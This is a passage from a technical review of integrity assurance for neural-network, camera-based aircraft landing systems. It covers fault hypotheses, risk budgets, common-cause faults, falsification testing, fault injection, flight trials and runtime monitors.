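Bougacha and colleagues varied the image source instead of the light. They trained 11 detectors: five on images from a single source, five on all sources except one, and one on all five sources. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. Leaving out one source usually made the detector worse, though it still did better than most detectors trained on a single source. The detector trained on Bing Maps worked fairly well on ArcGIS images and vice versa, presumably because both sources lay flat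 satellite pictures over the terrain. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth generalized best and the one trained on X-Plane worst.

The two experiments appear to give conflicting results for X-Plane. Chigot and colleagues' detector trained only on simulated daylight scored 59.04% on real daytime images, about the same as the one trained on real images. They suggest that earlier training on ordinary photographs helped. The real training set was also small, which made the score of the detector trained on it easy to match. Poor transfer between simulators is therefore not a good predictor of poor transfer to real images. Leaving a source out of training is still a useful test of unfamiliar appearance, because the runways and poses stay the same while the appearance changes.

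Neither experiment tests fog or rain, and Chigot and colleagues compare only two light levels, day and night. Supporting an integrity claim would require measuring the corner error at several visibilities, for example 10, 7, 5 and 3 km. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* uses 6,730 real training images from 230 approaches at 95 airports, including night and different weather, but its test set contains only 38 approaches at ten airports. If one in 20 of those were foggy, that would be about two approaches, far too few to measure how the error changes with visibility.

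### What simulated weather leaves out

*PASS* uses a simulator to vary the light, weather and objects in view, such as birds, while keeping the flight path, camera and runway constant, so that an error can be traced to the change that caused it. In real rain, however, several things change together: gusts turn the aircraft, drops collect in front of the camera, the camera changes its exposure and the wet runway reflects its own lights. Testing each effect separately can miss an error that occurs only when several are combined.

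The range of conditions is also limited. The lighting examples in *PASS* are morning, noon and dusk. Simulated markings tend to be clean and complete, and a case such as old paint next to a temporary threshold appears only if someone thinks to include it.

Realistic scenery does not show that the errors are realistic. *PASS* compares 404 simulated images with 469 real ones and tests, for example, whether a simulated desert airport resembles real desert airports more than it resembles most other types. In five selected runs, between 90.1% and 94.8% of the simulated images pass. But for coastal airports in the middle of the approach, the share is 48.8% in four runs and 92.7% in the fifth, although the runs differ only in the random starting point of the calculation. The measure also covers the whole scene, so passing does not show that a rendered runway corner behaves like a real one in haze.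 *PASS* acknowledges that simulated data cannot replace validation with real flights.

### Why the stated uncertainty can stay small

A network learns to predict its uncertainty from the same images that teach it to find the corners. Valentin and colleagues' penalty compares the predicted σ with the actual error on each training image. The network therefore learns to predict a large σ for blurred runway edges if they led to large errors in training, but it is never trained to do so for a displaced threshold if no training image contained one.

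Their network reduces the image to a set of numerical features, averages them over the crop, computes their sum using learned weights, and takes the exponential to obtain σ. The exponential only ensures that σ is positive. No step measures how far the image is from those in the training set, so an unfamiliar image can produce a large or small σ, depending on how its features combine with the weights.

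The end of the pavement before a displaced threshold is often a sharp, high-contrast line. A network that has learned to associate sharp lines with small errors will place its corners there with a σ of perhaps one pixel. In the earlier example at 3 km, these corners are about 15 pixels from the threshold in the database. The small σ is a reasonable estimate of how precisely the network has located the line, but it does not include the chance that the network has found the wrong line.

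Training with artificial disturbances reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* adds changes in colour and contrast, blur, shadows and blanked-out patches to its training images. This makes more kinds of poor image familiar, but artificial blur is the same at every distance, whereas fog affects the far end of the runway most. The problem also arises in practice, since the predicted spread, σ, responded inconsistently on real foggy approaches at Charlotte, as mentioned earlier. Designers therefore need a separate monitor for unfamiliar input and cannot rely on σ alone.

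### Whether these causes can be bounded like ionospheric slope

Some of these causes have parameters that designers can bound much as GBAS engineers bounded the slope of an ionospheric front. Others have a measurable parameter but no dependable link between it and the position error:

| Cause | Possible parameter | Link to the corner error |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced or relocated threshold | Length of the stretch | Direct, from geometry |
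| Camera misalignment | Angle | Direct, from geometry |
| Motion blur | Rotation rate and exposure time | Mostly direct |
| Fog and haze | Visibility | Direct as far as contrast, then dependent on the network |
| Low sun | Angle between the sun and the camera's axis | Dependent on cloud, lens, surface and network |
| Dirt on the lens | Covered share of the image | Dependent on where the dirt is |
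| Night, snow, wet surface | No single parameter | Known only from tests |

The first three rows suit the GBAS method best. Charts give the length of every permanent displacement, and installation tolerances limit the camera's angle, so designers can calculate the worst position error for each runway without knowing how often it occurs. They still have to decide whether the network might mark the wrong line, but usually only a few lines are candidates, such as the pavement end, the threshold bar and the end of the chevrons.

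The sun's angle is the easiest weather or light parameter to determine, because software can calculate it from the time, the position and the runway heading. A rule could exclude approaches with the sun within a certain angle of the camera's axis. This would avoid direct glare, but not reflections from a wet runway or shadows cast when the sun is behind the aircraft.

Visibility is the most promising parameter for fog, but a minimum visibility does not limit the error in the way that a maximum slope does. In the GBAS formula, the range error grows in proportion to the slope, so limiting the slope also limits the error. In fog, the worst error can occur at an intermediate visibility, because the network produces no output in dense fog. With the invented contrast limit of 10% and a visibility of 7.2 km, the near end of a 3,000 m runway becomes visible 5.5 km from the threshold, and the far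 end only at 2.5 km. At 70 m/s, the image shows an incomplete runway for about 43 seconds. Lowering the visibility to 6 km moves this period closer to the runway without shortening it. For both ends to be visible from the start of the LARD 2.0 domain at 6 km, the visibility would have to be almost 12 km.

That minimum would exclude many ordinary days, and it depends on the 10% limit, which is a property of the network. Engineers would have to measure that limit, then remeasure it after retraining. Real haze also varies along the approach, so a single value from the airport may not describe the view from the aircraft.

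Mourning, Wang and Murray (2025) report in *AIR-VIEW* that no public image set labelled with visibility at the distances that matter for aviation was large and varied enough, so they built one from a year of FAA weather camera images. Their set can help train software to estimate visibility from an image. To relate visibility to corner errors, engineers would also need images from approaching aircraft, each with the visibility and true position recorded.

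## What an incomplete fault list does to an integrity claim

Designers calculate integrity risk as a sum over fault hypotheses. They multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that it leads to an error beyond the alert limit without an alert, then add the products and the unmonitored risk:

integrity risk ≤ P(H₀) × m₀ + P(H₁) × m₁ + P(H₂) × m₂ + … + unmonitored risk

H₀ is the fault-free case, and H₁, H₂ and so on are the listed faults. Each m is the chance of an undetected excessive error in the corresponding case. Designers have no m for an unmonitored fault, so they count every such fault as hazardous.

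The table works this out for a system that uses four runway corners. The budget of 2 in 10 million per approach, and the share of it allotted to ordinary noise, come from Thys and colleagues. The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner comes from Bruvik and colleagues.

| Case | Probability | Chance of an undetected excessive error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Almost 1 | 0.4 in ten million | 0.4 in ten million |
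| One faulty corner | 4 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1.0 in ten million |
| Two or more faulty corners | 0.6 in ten million | Counted as certain | 0.6 in ten million |
| Total | | | 2.0 in ten million |

The third row is unmonitored because the residual test can check only one faulty corner out of four. The second row gets the rest of the budget, so the test may miss one single-corner fault in 4,000.

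### Where an unlisted fault ends up

The sum bounds the total risk only if every approach falls under exactly one of its cases. If faults outside the list occur with probability q, the real risk can exceed the sum by up to q.

The table does not reveal such a gap, because its probabilities still add up to one. Designers calculate the probability of the fault-free case by subtracting the probabilities of the listed faults from one. For Bruvik and colleagues, it is the probability that no corner is faulty, (1 − p)⁴, where p is the fault rate of one corner. An approach with an unlisted fault therefore counts as fault-free, the case with the smallest chance of a hazard. Suppose that unlisted faults occur on one approach in 100,000. They then add only 4 in ten trillion to the calculated risk. If every one of them misleads the crew, their real contribution is one in 100,000, which is 25 million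 times as large.

A solver can converge to a wrong pose from correct corners. If the fault list includes only biased measurements, the approach counts as fault-free, because no measurement is biased. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* concludes that such a list covers the main satellite faults but is too narrow for cameras.

Adding more combinations of faulty keypoints to the list would not solve this. With 30 keypoints, there are more than a billion possible combinations of faulty and sound ones, which is too many to check in flight, and even a complete list of them would omit solver failures.

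### Why designers cannot simply allow every fault

A list that allowed every possible shift of the corners would be complete in that respect, but the protection level would be infinite. Bruvik and colleagues rate each fault by a slope:

g = error in the estimated pose / misfit between the corners and the runway shape

The image coordinates of the four runway corners can shift in eight independent ways, and changes in the six pose values can produce six of these. A shift made up only of those six leaves no misfit, so the ratio of pose error to misfit has a zero denominator and no finite bound covers the fault. This happens when the system mistakes a parallel runway for the intended one.

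If only one corner can be faulty, some misfit normally remains and the slope is finite. The software finds the direction of shift with the largest slope, then the largest shift in that direction that the residual test could miss with the permitted probability. It repeats this for each corner and uses the worst result. Designers therefore do not need to know how far or in which direction a faulty corner moves, but they do need to know which corners can be faulty together.

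### Four to 30 keypoints on a simulated runway

Bruvik and colleagues tested their method on a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide. The camera had 4000 × 3000 pixels and was 1 km before the threshold, 150 m above the ground and in line with the runway. They used no neural network. They added independent, normally distributed noise of one pixel to each coordinate and assumed that each keypoint fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000. The integrity budget was one in 100,000.

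With the four corners alone, the along-track protection level was more than 400 m. Adding keypoints along the runway edges reduced it to about 32 m with 20 keypoints and to less than 26 m with 30. The simulated aircraft was more than twice as high as it would be on a 3° path, so these values do not directly apply to a normal approach.

On a 3° path, 2 km out and with four corners, the along-track bound exceeded 700 m. The sideways and vertical bounds were between 24 and 52 m, which put the vertical bound far above an alert limit of 10 m. With the attitude assumed known, the simulated bounds were less than 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. The vertical bound would then meet the limit if the attitude is as trustworthy as the calculation assumes.

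Reducing the budget from one in 100,000 to the two in ten million of Thys and colleagues, a factor of 50, increases both the noise term and the fault term of the four-corner bound by slightly less than a fifth. The tails of a bell curve are so thin that a slightly wider bound excludes almost all of the remaining noise. A stricter budget for a listed fault therefore widens the bound only slightly, as long as the test can detect the fault.

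The fault rate matters more, because the risk of two faulty corners grows with the square of that rate. If each corner failed once in 5,500 approaches instead of once in 10,000, the unmonitored risk alone would use up the budget of 2 in ten million.

Bruvik and colleagues state that no calibrated fault model exists for neural networks that predict keypoints, whereas satellite fault rates are based on years of monitoring. They therefore divide the budget equally between noise and faults, and they leave measuring the fault rate and testing on real runway images to future work. Their results are useful for comparing designs, such as four keypoints with 20, but the absolute values would apply to an aircraft only if its network failed as rarely and as independently as they assume.

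More keypoints also mean more opportunities for faults. Among 30 keypoints with independent faults, two or more are faulty about 4.3 times in a million. If the system monitors only single faults, this probability takes up 43% of the budget in the simulation and is about 22 times the stricter budget, which it already exceeds with seven keypoints. The system therefore has to monitor pairs as well, which makes the bound somewhat larger. The probability of three or more faults is negligible if faults are independent, at about one in 100 billion with five keypoints and 4 in a billion with 30. It grows with the number of keypoints by Bruvik and colleagues' own formula, although they write that extra keypoints dilute it.

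### When one cause affects all four corners

The probability of several faulty corners is so small because the corners are assumed to fail independently. If each corner fails independently once in 10,000 approaches, two particular corners fail together once in 100 million. Four corners form six pairs, which gives the 6 in 100 million in the earlier table.

Now suppose that one in ten of each corner's faults has a cause that affects all four corners at once. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction, here 0.1. The calculation has two parts:

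- Each corner still has independent faults at a rate of 0.9 in 10,000. Two or more of these coincide about 5 times in 100 million.
- The common cause occurs at a rate of 0.1 × 1 in 10,000, or one in 100,000. There is no further multiplication, because a single event produces all four faults.

The total is about one in 100,000, which is 50 times the budget of two in ten million. Even if designers gave the whole budget to common-cause faults, at most one corner fault in 500 could be common-cause.

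The simulation's budget is also one in 100,000, and the two parts together slightly exceed it. Bruvik and colleagues' algorithm first subtracts the unmonitored risk from the budget and then divides the rest between noise and faults. Here the remainder would be negative, so the algorithm could not produce a protection level.

Adding redundancy reduces only the independent part:

| Design | Unmonitored risk, independent faults | Unmonitored risk, one fault in ten shared by all keypoints |
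|---|---|---|
| Four corners, attitude unknown, one fault monitored | 0.6 in ten million | 100 in ten million |
| Four corners, attitude known, two faults monitored | 0.00004 in ten million | 100 in ten million |
| 30 keypoints, attitude unknown, two faults monitored | 0.04 in ten million | 100 in ten million |

If the designers assume independence, the second design appears 15,000 times better than the first. With the common cause, they are equally bad.

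Each corner is wrong one time in 10,000 in both columns, so engineers cannot tell from that rate which column applies. They also have to record which corners were wrong at the same time.

The figure of one fault in ten is invented, but there are good reasons to doubt that camera errors are independent. Haze can move both far corners, and runway lights outside the painted edges can move all four. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* includes an image of an unevenly lit chessboard on which a conventional corner detector visibly misplaced about half of the corners. Running the detector again gave almost the same errors. The review also reports that a large share of the features in an image, sometimes more than half, is often biased. The chessboard result may not apply to runways, and many of these biases may be too small to count as faults. But an error that affects half of the features and recurs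 in each run is very different from independent faults at a rate of one in 10,000.

Shared errors can also cause software that removes faulty measurements to discard good ones. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* gives the example of a data set in which 60% of the measurements have the same large bias. A method that rejects the minority would discard the good 40%. With 30 keypoints, removing those inconsistent with the rest could therefore make the position estimate less accurate.

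Despite the 50-fold excess, a crew may receive dangerous guidance less often than once in 100,000 approaches, because some common causes shift the corners too little to matter and others distort the runway enough for the residual test to detect them. Designers may take credit for this only if they add the fault to the list, describe how it moves the corners, and show how often the checks miss it. If such a fault occurs once in 100,000 approaches and its share of the budget is 1 in ten million, the checks may miss no more than one case in 100. A wrong-runway lock leaves no misfit, so a different check would have to meet that limit.

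All of these figures treat one in 10,000 as a rate per approach. Bruvik and colleagues calculate a bound for a single image and do not model how long a fault lasts. If the rate applied to each image, the risk over a whole approach would be higher unless faults occurred in long runs of consecutive images.

### The Safran and ENAC allocation

Thys and colleagues, from the French equipment maker Safran and France's civil aviation university ENAC, start from the accident rate that aviation accepts and work down to the camera. Their allocation follows these steps:

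| Step | Risk per approach |
|---|---|
| Acceptable rate of accidents that destroy the aircraft | 0.1 in ten million |
| About ten incidents for every accident | 1 in ten million |
| Half for integrity, half for continuity | 0.5 in ten million |
| Crew prevents six of seven integrity failures from becoming incidents | 3.5 in ten million |
| Part for causes outside the aircraft's equipment | 2 in ten million |
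| Of this, ordinary image noise | 0.4 in ten million |
| Of this, camera measurement faults | 1.6 in ten million |

The aircraft's own equipment has a separate allocation of 1 in 10 million. Thys and colleagues leave open whether the camera equipment needs its own allocation or can fit within this one.

The camera can use the full budget of 2 in ten million because only one branch, satellite or camera, supplies the position at a time. In *Integrity And Continuity Concepts of a Vision-Integrated Navigation System*, the conference paper behind the article, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues proposed this separation because a camera introduces new failure modes. In a combined system, these would leave less of the budget for satellite faults.

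The last row corrects a misprint in the article's fault share, which is ten times too small to match the total. Dividing the corrected share by the assumed rate of 1.6 faults in 10,000 approaches gives a limit of one missed fault in 1,000, if a fault lasts for the whole approach. The printed share would give 1 in 10,000. For a fault that the residual test can detect, this stricter limit increases the fault term of the protection level by only about 8% at the false-alarm rate of Bruvik and colleagues. A designer who uses this allocation can therefore adopt 1 in 10,000 and avoid relying on the correction.

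The assumed fault rate is a bigger weakness. Thys and colleagues took a value of one in 10,000 from an earlier study of a system that combined satellites, inertial sensors and a camera, then raised it slightly as a precaution. Bruvik and colleagues also chose one in 10,000, but for each keypoint. With four corners, that means a fault on 4 approaches in 10,000, two and a half times the rate in the Safran and ENAC allocation. Neither group based its value on recorded failures of a runway network.

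The allocation also has only one fault hypothesis, that a bias affects one or more landmarks. This includes common causes, which a list of single-corner faults would leave out, but a single number then covers very different faults. If one fault in ten moves all four corners without leaving a misfit, the residual test misses at least that tenth, which is 100 times the permitted one in 1,000. A designer who tested the monitor only on single misplaced corners might measure one miss in 1,000 and wrongly conclude that it meets the requirement.

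This allocation gives no share to faults that are not measurement biases, such as a solver failure. The shares for noise and measurement faults add up to the full 2 in ten million, leaving nothing for unlisted faults.

### Four ways to treat a fault that designers cannot rule out

Designers can respond to a known gap, or to the suspicion of one, in four ways:

| Response | What they have to justify | What it costs |
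|---|---|---|
| Assume that the worst bounded fault is always present | A limit on its size | A larger bound on every approach |
| Assign it a rate | How often it occurs under the conditions of use | Collecting the evidence |
| Reserve part of the budget for unlisted faults | That all of them together are rarer than the reserve | A slightly larger bound |
| Narrow the permitted use | That the aircraft stays within the new limits | Fewer approaches on which the system is available |

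GBAS takes the first approach for ionospheric fronts, and it is practical for cameras too when a single corner is misplaced. If designers assume that one corner is always faulty, the residual test must miss the fault no more than once in ten million times, instead of once in 4,000. The fault term of the protection level then grows by about a fifth, and designers no longer need a rate for single-corner faults to calculate it. But they still need that rate to calculate the risk of two faulty corners, and the noise has to follow a normal distribution out past five standard deviations.

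If a fault leaves no misfit, the bound has to include the whole error. This is feasible for a small, well-controlled error such as camera misalignment. In the earlier example with inertial attitude, a pitch error of 0.1° changed the computed height by about 13 m, so a mount that mechanics can keep within 0.02° would add about 2.6 m to the bound. It is not feasible for haze that hides 500 m of runway, because the resulting 18 m error exceeds the alert limit by itself.

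Assigning a rate suits haze better, especially when combined with a check. If the fault's share of the budget is 1 in ten million and no check detects it, it can be allowed to occur at most once in ten million approaches. If a test of image contrast catches 99 cases in 100, that limit rises to once in 100,000 approaches. The check also has to work quickly. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, on advanced integrity monitoring by satellite receivers, requires a warning within six seconds on approaches to 200 feet. At Daedalean's frame rate, a check that averages 36 images takes the full six seconds.

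A fault rate is justified only for the conditions in which engineers measured it. If haze faults occur once in 100,000 approaches on average, but nearly all of them occur at one coastal airport in autumn, the average understates the risk to crews landing there in that season.

The easiest response to write down is to reserve part of the risk budget for unlisted faults. Setting aside half of the 2 in ten million makes the protection level only 2 to 3% larger, again because the tails of a bell curve are thin. But the reserve assumes that unlisted faults together occur less than once in ten million approaches, and this assumption needs evidence as much as any other rate in the sum. Without evidence, the reserve mainly makes the assumption visible, which is still better than counting approaches with unlisted faults as fault-free.

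Narrowing the use is the only one of the four that can make unlisted faults rarer. Designers could approve the system for individual runways, in daylight and good visibility, after surveying the markings and flying test approaches to each one. The network would then encounter fewer unfamiliar scenes, and a given amount of testing would cover a larger share of the scenes it does encounter. The aircraft could still leave these conditions without anyone noticing, for instance when an airport repaints a threshold between surveys, so the sum needs a separate entry for that risk.

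The choice depends on what designers know about a fault. If they can limit its size and the resulting error fits within the alert limit, the safest option is to assume the fault is always present, because this depends least on statistics. If they know only its frequency, they have to use a rate. For faults that nobody has thought of, they know neither, so they can only keep a reserve and narrow the system's use. The reserve is credible only if the use is narrow enough for engineers to have observed most of what can happen in it.

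### What a Good–Turing estimate says about unseen faults

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a record of observations has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen:

probability of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

In an invented example, engineers record one million approaches with an independent measurement of the aircraft's position. They find 160 faults, the rate that Thys and colleagues assume, and sort them into 25 fault modes. Eight modes appear only once. The chance that the next fault will belong to a new mode is therefore about 8 in 160, or 5%.

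Leaving out each recorded fault in turn shows how often a fault's mode would have been missing from the list. Of the 160 faults, 152 share a mode with at least one other record. The remaining eight are each the only record of their mode, so those modes would have been missing. If the next fault resembles the recorded ones, the chance that its mode is not on the list is about 8 in 160, or 5%.

The integrity calculation needs this as a rate per approach. Eight modes seen once each in one million approaches give a rate of 8 in a million, 40 times the entire budget. To meet a reserve of 1 in ten million, the record would have to cover ten million approaches even if just one mode had been seen once.

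If no mode appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but this does not show that the list is complete. A mode that occurs on 3 approaches in a million has a 5% chance of not appearing at all in one million approaches, even though its rate is 15 times the budget. The estimate also gives only the combined probability of unseen modes, not what they are or how large an error they cause, so the designers have to count all of them as hazardous.

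The method assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions as future approaches. Successive images are not independent, because a single encounter with haze can affect hundreds of them. If engineers count images instead of approaches, almost no mode appears only once and the estimate falls towards zero. Counting approaches is better but may not be enough, because several aircraft can land in the same haze.

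Test flights and image collections usually fail to satisfy the second part. Test crews may avoid bad weather, which leaves rare modes out of the record. Engineers may instead look for difficult scenes, which helps them find new modes but makes the frequencies meaningless. Retraining the network also changes which faults occur, so the old counts no longer describe the system in use.

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the faults. If they put the eight unusual cases into one category called "other", no mode appears only once and the estimate drops from 8 in a million to zero. If they treat every fault as a separate mode, the estimate rises to 160 in a million. They should therefore fix the categories before looking at the data, and base them on how the corners move, because the hypotheses in the sum must be defined that way.

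## Checking the threat model against evidence and revising it

Engineers can check a threat model in four steps. They search for failures in simulation, inject each listed fault, compare the system's output with flight recordings, and watch for events in service that fit no entry. Each step can show that the list needs a new fault mode or that an existing entry needs a wider bound:

| Check | Add a fault mode if | Widen a bound if |
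|---|---|---|
| Search in simulation | A dangerous error moves the corners in a way that no entry describes | A listed effect exceeds its limit under permitted conditions |
| Injection of listed faults | The fault also has a second, unlisted effect | The position error is larger than calculated, or the checks miss the fault more often |
| Flight recordings | An error lasts for many images and has no listed cause | A recorded shift exceeds its limit, or the errors scatter more than the nominal model allows |
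| Events in service | An event fits no entry | An event fits an entry but exceeds its limit or assumed rate |

### Searching for failures in simulation

In falsification, software varies the starting conditions and disturbances of a simulated flight until the flight breaks a written requirement. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a light twin-engined aircraft landing at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in the X-Plane simulator. A network trained on 450 simulator images found the runway, and conventional software located the runway's corners by matching each image against reference images. Five requirements limited the aircraft's speed in three directions and its deviation from the planned path.

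The team first gave the autopilot the true position with artificial noise added to one quantity at a time. The autopilot tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m sideways, 15% in distance and 16% in height. The camera's average errors were only 0.28 m sideways and 0.69 m in height. Landings that started on the planned path broke no requirement.

When guided by its true position, the aircraft met the requirements from starting offsets of −6 to +7 m sideways and −9 to +8 m vertically from the path. When guided by the camera, these ranges shrank to −4 to +6 m and −7 to +6 m. In the worst failures, the aircraft usually swung so strongly that the runway left the image. A fault list based on still images would probably omit this fault, because the system's own guidance helps cause it.

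The study covered only the last 800 m of the approach to one runway, without wind, and the tool tried only five noise samples for each limit. The requirements were also loose. They allowed the aircraft to be up to 134 m either side of the centreline at 800 m, which is over three times the Category I horizontal alert limit. For an integrity claim, the search should instead be for position errors that exceed the protection level without an alert.

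For each image, Theau and Ducoffe searched for the rotation and contrast change that caused the largest position error. Their method divides the permitted range into boxes and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst case. Within ten rounds it had discarded over 80% of the range. A standard method that follows the gradient of the error often did worse than random sampling, so finding no large error this way is weak evidence of safety.

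With up to 10° of added roll and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, the box method pushed the median error over 1,000 m within two seconds of computing per image. Making 90% of the images fail took about 15° of added roll at distances under 2,600 m and about 30° at greater distances.

These results are hard to apply to a threat model. The study used only 100 images and counted a position estimate as failed only when its error exceeded 1,000 m, a hundred times the 10 m vertical alert limit. It also scored a missed runway as a 5,000 m error, so some of the failures may be missing outputs rather than wrong ones. The mathematical guarantee that the search approaches the worst case holds only while the detector selects the same candidate box, so it does not cover a jump to another runway.

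A search to test the threat model would need to set its threshold near the alert limit, count lost outputs separately, and let the detector change boxes. If it found a corner shift larger than the bound allows inside the permitted domain, the designers would have to widen the bound or narrow the domain.

### Injecting the faults on the list

Fault injection tests whether a known fault has the effect stated in its threat model entry and how often the checks miss it. Engineers can shift the detected corners directly, which tests the solver and the residual test, or alter the image, which also tests the network. They need both methods because shifting the far corners by 2 pixels shows what happens if haze causes an error of that size, but only a hazy image can show whether the network makes that error.

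The tests should cover the whole range of each parameter, because the worst case may lie in the middle, as it can in fog. They should also go slightly beyond the stated bound. If the position error rises steeply there, a small mistake in the bound could be dangerous.

To show with 95% confidence that the checks miss no more than one case in 100, engineers need about 300 independent cases without a miss. For a limit of one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Thousands of images of the same ten runways do not count as independent cases.

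Fault injection cannot show how often a fault occurs, and it covers only faults that are already on the list. An entry on the list can also leave out the dangerous case, as happens in the FAA-sponsored hazard assessment in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The assessment covers a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. For unfamiliar images, the only effect it lists is that a filter rejects the image and the network produces no output. An unfamiliar image that passes the filter and causes wrong steering needs its own entry. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive.

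### Comparing the output with flight recordings

In flight, errors occur in combinations that nobody planned. Daedalean and the FAA flew their system in Florida on 31 March 2021, in a Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing. Balduzzi and colleagues report two flights with 18 approaches, although their appendix lists plots for 20. The runways included two at Vero Beach that were not in the network's training data. Besides ordinary landings, the pilot flew descents of 3° to 8°, abrupt manoeuvres and an approach at dusk. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that the team understood its failures.

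The flights did not test the system's detector for unfamiliar images, which was switched off because it was unfinished. The camera system also used GPS to help select the runway at the start, so the trial did not show that the camera could identify the runway on its own.

FAA observers checked whether the outline drawn on the display matched the runway. When the runway is distant, an observer with a cockpit tablet could easily overlook a corner error of a pixel or two, which is enough to put the position hundreds of metres off. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that a visually correct outline guarantees a correct position if the runway data are also correct. Checking the position requires a recorded reference position whose error is small compared with the alert limit.

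Even after 20 approaches without a dangerous error, the failure rate could still be as high as one approach in seven, at 95% confidence. Engineers would need about 19,000 approaches without a fault to support the rate of 1.6 in 10,000 that the Safran and ENAC allocation assumes. Test flights are better for finding new fault modes and checking the size of known ones than for estimating rates.

### Three kinds of monitor

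Once the system is in service, nobody labels the images, so a monitor may give the first sign of an unlisted fault. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* separates three kinds according to what they examine:

- An operational domain monitor uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft is within the declared conditions.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor compares the image with the training images before the network processes it. The study calls this out-of-distribution monitoring.
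- A model-behaviour monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or output. The study calls this out-of-model-scope monitoring.

The study tested one simple monitor of each kind on a runway detector trained with 6,410 images of 22 runways. The domain monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training set. The behaviour monitor rejected a detection if the detector's internal values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

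Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected, share of all images | Correct results rejected, share of all images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
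| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have removed about 41% of the errors, so the images that passed were only slightly more reliable than the full set. On this test, only the behaviour monitor was clearly better than chance.

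This comparison somewhat underrates the domain monitor. The monitor should reject an image from outside the domain even if the detector is right, because the integrity claim does not cover that image. The study, however, concludes that the monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

In a second experiment, the researchers added brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise to the images at three strengths. They left the position data unchanged, so the domain monitor could not react. The input monitor rejected nearly every image with strong fog, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. In light fog it rejected 40% of the images but missed 63% of the errors, and the accepted images had a slightly higher error rate (25.5%) than the whole set (24.2%). A network is also most likely to detect a runway with its far end missing in light fog.

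The detector was wrong on 82% of images with strong noise, and the behaviour monitor caught only 6% of those errors. This is probably because the monitor checks detected boxes, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway, a failure that affects continuity rather than integrity.

Applied to the fault modes in a threat model, the three kinds have different gaps:

| Monitor | Faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal |
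|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Aircraft outside the approach cone; night, low sun or poor reported visibility, if it receives those data | Unfamiliar markings, dirt on the lens, local haze |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Dense fog, glare, strong blur or noise | Displaced threshold or wrong runway in an ordinary-looking image |
| Model behaviour | Misplaced corners or boxes with unusual internal values | Wrong runway that the network detects normally, missed runway |

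None of the monitors can detect an outdated runway database or a slightly misaligned camera, because the conditions, the image and the network's behaviour can all be normal when these faults are present. Detecting them, or a lock on a similar parallel runway, requires a comparison with information from outside the camera system. The domain monitor in the experiment also needs a position from another source, and that position may be unavailable when satellite navigation fails.

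Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a more elaborate behaviour monitor. Their network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. They broke these descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns that behaved the same way across four image sources as content, such as runway edges, and the rest as style, such as colour or haze. The monitor uses 34 patterns, 78% of them content, to check whether the network has found enough runway features.

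Given one suitable and one unsuitable image, the monitor ranked them correctly 96% of the time. But the test set was artificial, and this score does not give the miss rate at any particular alarm setting. A parallel runway also has all the right features, so the monitor would probably accept it.

### Watching for events in service

A camera system used as a backup can run on every approach while the satellite position is good. Software can compare the two positions and save the recording when they disagree. A disagreement can also come from the satellite receiver, so an engineer has to examine each case before attributing it to the camera.

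The threshold for saving a recording should be well below the alert limit, because an error that exceeds the protection level but stays within the alert limit puts nobody in danger but still means the bound has failed. An airline that flies 500 approaches a day would need about 38 days to record 19,000 approaches, which is enough to test the assumed fault rate if no fault occurs. At that rate, recording ten million approaches would take 55 years.

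The comparison does not reveal every problem. For example, if the system accurately guides the aircraft to a closed runway, the two positions agree. Crew reports, go-arounds and airport notices therefore belong in the same review.

### What regulators and standards groups have published

Most of the published material on learned systems in aircraft is guidance or research. The main texts differ in status:

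| Text | Status | Relevance to the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| ARP 4761 and ARP 4754A, from the standards body SAE | Established industry practice, without legal force of its own | Hazard analysis and the assurance level of each function |
| Concept paper from the European regulator EASA, Issue 02 (2024) | Guidance | Operational domain, monitoring and learning assurance |
| Statement of concerns from the joint SAE and EUROCAE group (2021) | Preparatory report | Gaps in existing standards |
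| FAA-sponsored reports (2021 and 2026) | Research, which both reports state is not FAA policy | Worked examples |

EASA's definition of the operational design domain includes limits on environment, location and time of day. Valentin and colleagues find three monitoring targets in EASA's guidance: the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. They mark several of the relevant items as "anticipated", and in May 2026 they still described the guidance as proposed. Balduzzi and colleagues wrote that applicants could use the first edition to prepare until EASA had rules and accepted methods of compliance.

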